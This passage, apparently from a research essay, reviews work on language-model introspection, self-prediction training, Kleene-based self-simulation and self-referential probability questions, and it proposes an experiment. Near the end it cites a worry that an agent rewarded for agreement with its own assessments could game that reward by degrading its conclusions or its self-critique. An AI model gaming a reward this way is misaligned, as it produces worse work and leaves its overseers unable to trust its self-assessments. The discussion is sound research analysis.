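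Experiments on models' internal states add little to this, because those described here don't show that a model can read a probability from its internal activity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a method that Jack Lindsey introduced in 2025. The experimenter adds a pattern representing a concept to the network's internal activity, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about. After special training, one model noticed up to 95.5% of injections without false alarms and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. Without such training, two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) could tell that something had changed but not what, and tended to guess "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether even accurate detection might only be sensitivity to an irregularity.

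### Training a model on its own behaviour

If self-knowledge is weak, developers can try to train it. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often four models agreed with various statements, then trained each model to predict its own rates of agreement. The predictions improved, but the training also changed the behaviour being predicted. Llama's behaviour shifted about five times as much as that of the smaller Gemma, and the trained Llama's predictions partly described its behaviour before training.

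Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. One could record the trained model's behaviour, train the original model on the new record, and repeat. A fixed point is a model that behaves as its latest record describes. Gemma nearly reached one after a single round. We can't tell from one round whether the procedure converges in general, since that depends on whether each shift is smaller than the last, as in the smoothed version of Alice's problem.

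This is the clearest evidence that trained systems encounter self-dependence. However, the dependence seems gradual, and it comes from training, which changes predictions and behaviour together. The theory of performative prediction describes it better than the semantics of π does.

### What a theorem about self-simulating programs shows

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make a more abstract argument in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They ask when an AI system could keep improving itself without human help, and base their answer on Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. Let f be any procedure that always finishes and turns the code of one program into the code of another. By the theorem, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does.

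Zhang and colleagues choose an f that turns a program x into a simulation of x for at most T steps. The theorem then yields a program that simulates itself for up to T steps. Adding procedures to evaluate the result and change the code gives a program that tests itself and produces a modified version. Both procedures and the simulation must always finish, which is why the simulation is limited to T steps.

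These results show that such programs exist. The claim that a system can sustain self-improvement only if it starts with this architecture is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues also judge, from a review of experiments, that current language models lack complete introspection. They say this doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

The theorem doesn't supply a self-consistent probability either. Suppose a program simulates itself for T steps to find out whether it will output 1, and then does the opposite. It can't finish within T steps, because its run would have to include a full simulation of itself plus the step of reversing the answer. The simulation therefore always stops before reaching an answer, and the program falls back on a default. This avoids a contradiction, but only because the simulation gives the program no information about its output. This is an inference from the construction,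 since the self-simulation part of the argument describes what programs do and assigns them no probabilities.

### An experiment that would test the question directly

The closest existing experiment is about truth. Suppose A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. The only consistent solution is that A and B are true and C is false. But each truth value depends on another, so the strong Kleene construction settles none of them. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four open models 56 such puzzles, each with exactly one solution. For comparison, Bae replaced enough of the references with "true" or "false" to break the circle without changing the solution.

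The models labeled the circular puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the comparison puzzles, and solved 32% of the circular puzzles and 72% of the comparison puzzles. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the inconsistency labels, because when Bae rewrote the circular puzzles as logically equivalent constraints that didn't mention truth, the models labeled far fewer of them inconsistent even though they solved only 18%. All four models are well behind the current frontier, so stronger models may not make this mistake.

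No published experiment appears to have asked a language model an undermining or self-supporting question about the probabilities it assigns. Such a question is easy to state in ordinary words. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), for example, uses the claim "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow".

An experimenter could ask a model "What percentage of your answers to this question are below 50?" in, say, 400 separate sessions, then compare its answers with the actual percentage below 50. A self-supporting version would ask what percentage are 50 or more. With 400 sessions, the typical sampling error is at most 2.5 percentage points.

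| The model's answers | Error on "below 50" | Error on "50 or more" |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 100 | 0 |
| always 30 | 70 | 30 |
| always 50 | 50 | 50 |
| always 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 49 in half the sessions, 51 in the rest | 1 | 1 |

A model that always gives the same answer must be wrong by at least 50 points on the undermining question. A model that randomises can be almost exactly right, like the contrary program with access to a reflective oracle. But a model might also answer around 50 because the question is strange, so the experimenter should try other thresholds. With a threshold of 80, a model that always answers 50 is wrong by 50 points. To do well, a model would have to answer just below 80 in about 80% of sessions and just above 80 in the others, staying as close to 80 as the prices in *Logical Induction* do.

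The experiment needs controls. One is to ask the model how often its answers to an unrelated question are below 50, which has an ordinary answer that the experimenter can measure. Another is to ask it about a different model's answers. If errors on the controls are as large as on the undermining question, the sceptic is right that ordinary unreliability outweighs any effect of the paradox. Much smaller errors on the controls would mean that self-reference causes a problem of its own. The self-supporting question, which has several consistent answers, would also show whether a model's separate sessions settle on the same one.

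In a second stage, the experimenter could tell the model the measured percentage and ask again. Suppose 62% of the first answers were below 50 and the model repeats that number. Its new answers are then all 62, so 0% of them are below 50. If the experimenter reports this new percentage and the model answers 0 each time, 100% of its answers are below 50. A model that always repeats the last measurement would keep alternating between 0 and 100, just as π alternates between 0 and 1 when it is recomputed.

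### Three possible uses of the semantics

Developers could use the semantics as a training target, rewarding a model for treating self-referential questions as some construction prescribes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several studies in which training made probabilities more coherent, but those studies concern ordinary coherence. On an undermining question, a reward for accuracy would favour a model that switches at random between 49 and 51, which would tell its users nothing useful. Agolli (2026) raises a related worry in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* An agent rewarded when its conclusions agree with its own assessments of them can earn the reward by making the conclusions worse or the assessments less critical. These problems, together with the shifts in behaviour that Blandfort and Pawar found, make training the use with the least support.

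Evaluators could instead use the semantics as a standard for grading answers. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that the probability axioms are a proper standard for some language models, especially those trained to be truthful. It relies on Joyce's accuracy argument, which holds the facts fixed while comparing credences, so it doesn't cover questions whose answers depend on the credence. The type-free constructions do cover them, but they give different results for π, so an evaluator would have to choose one before grading. The constructions could still help her identify questions that have no stable answer, so that she doesn't count every response to them as a mistake.

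The evidence best supports using the semantics to diagnose failures. Bae used Kripke's construction to separate puzzles that settle step by step from those that don't, and this distinction predicted where models would wrongly report a contradiction. That result is about truth, and nobody has shown the same for probabilities. But the method carries over to cases like the invoices, where the agent's forecasts for difficult batches would look badly calibrated. An engineer who traced what the outcome depends on would find that it depends on the forecast itself, and that she needs to change the question rather than add more training data.
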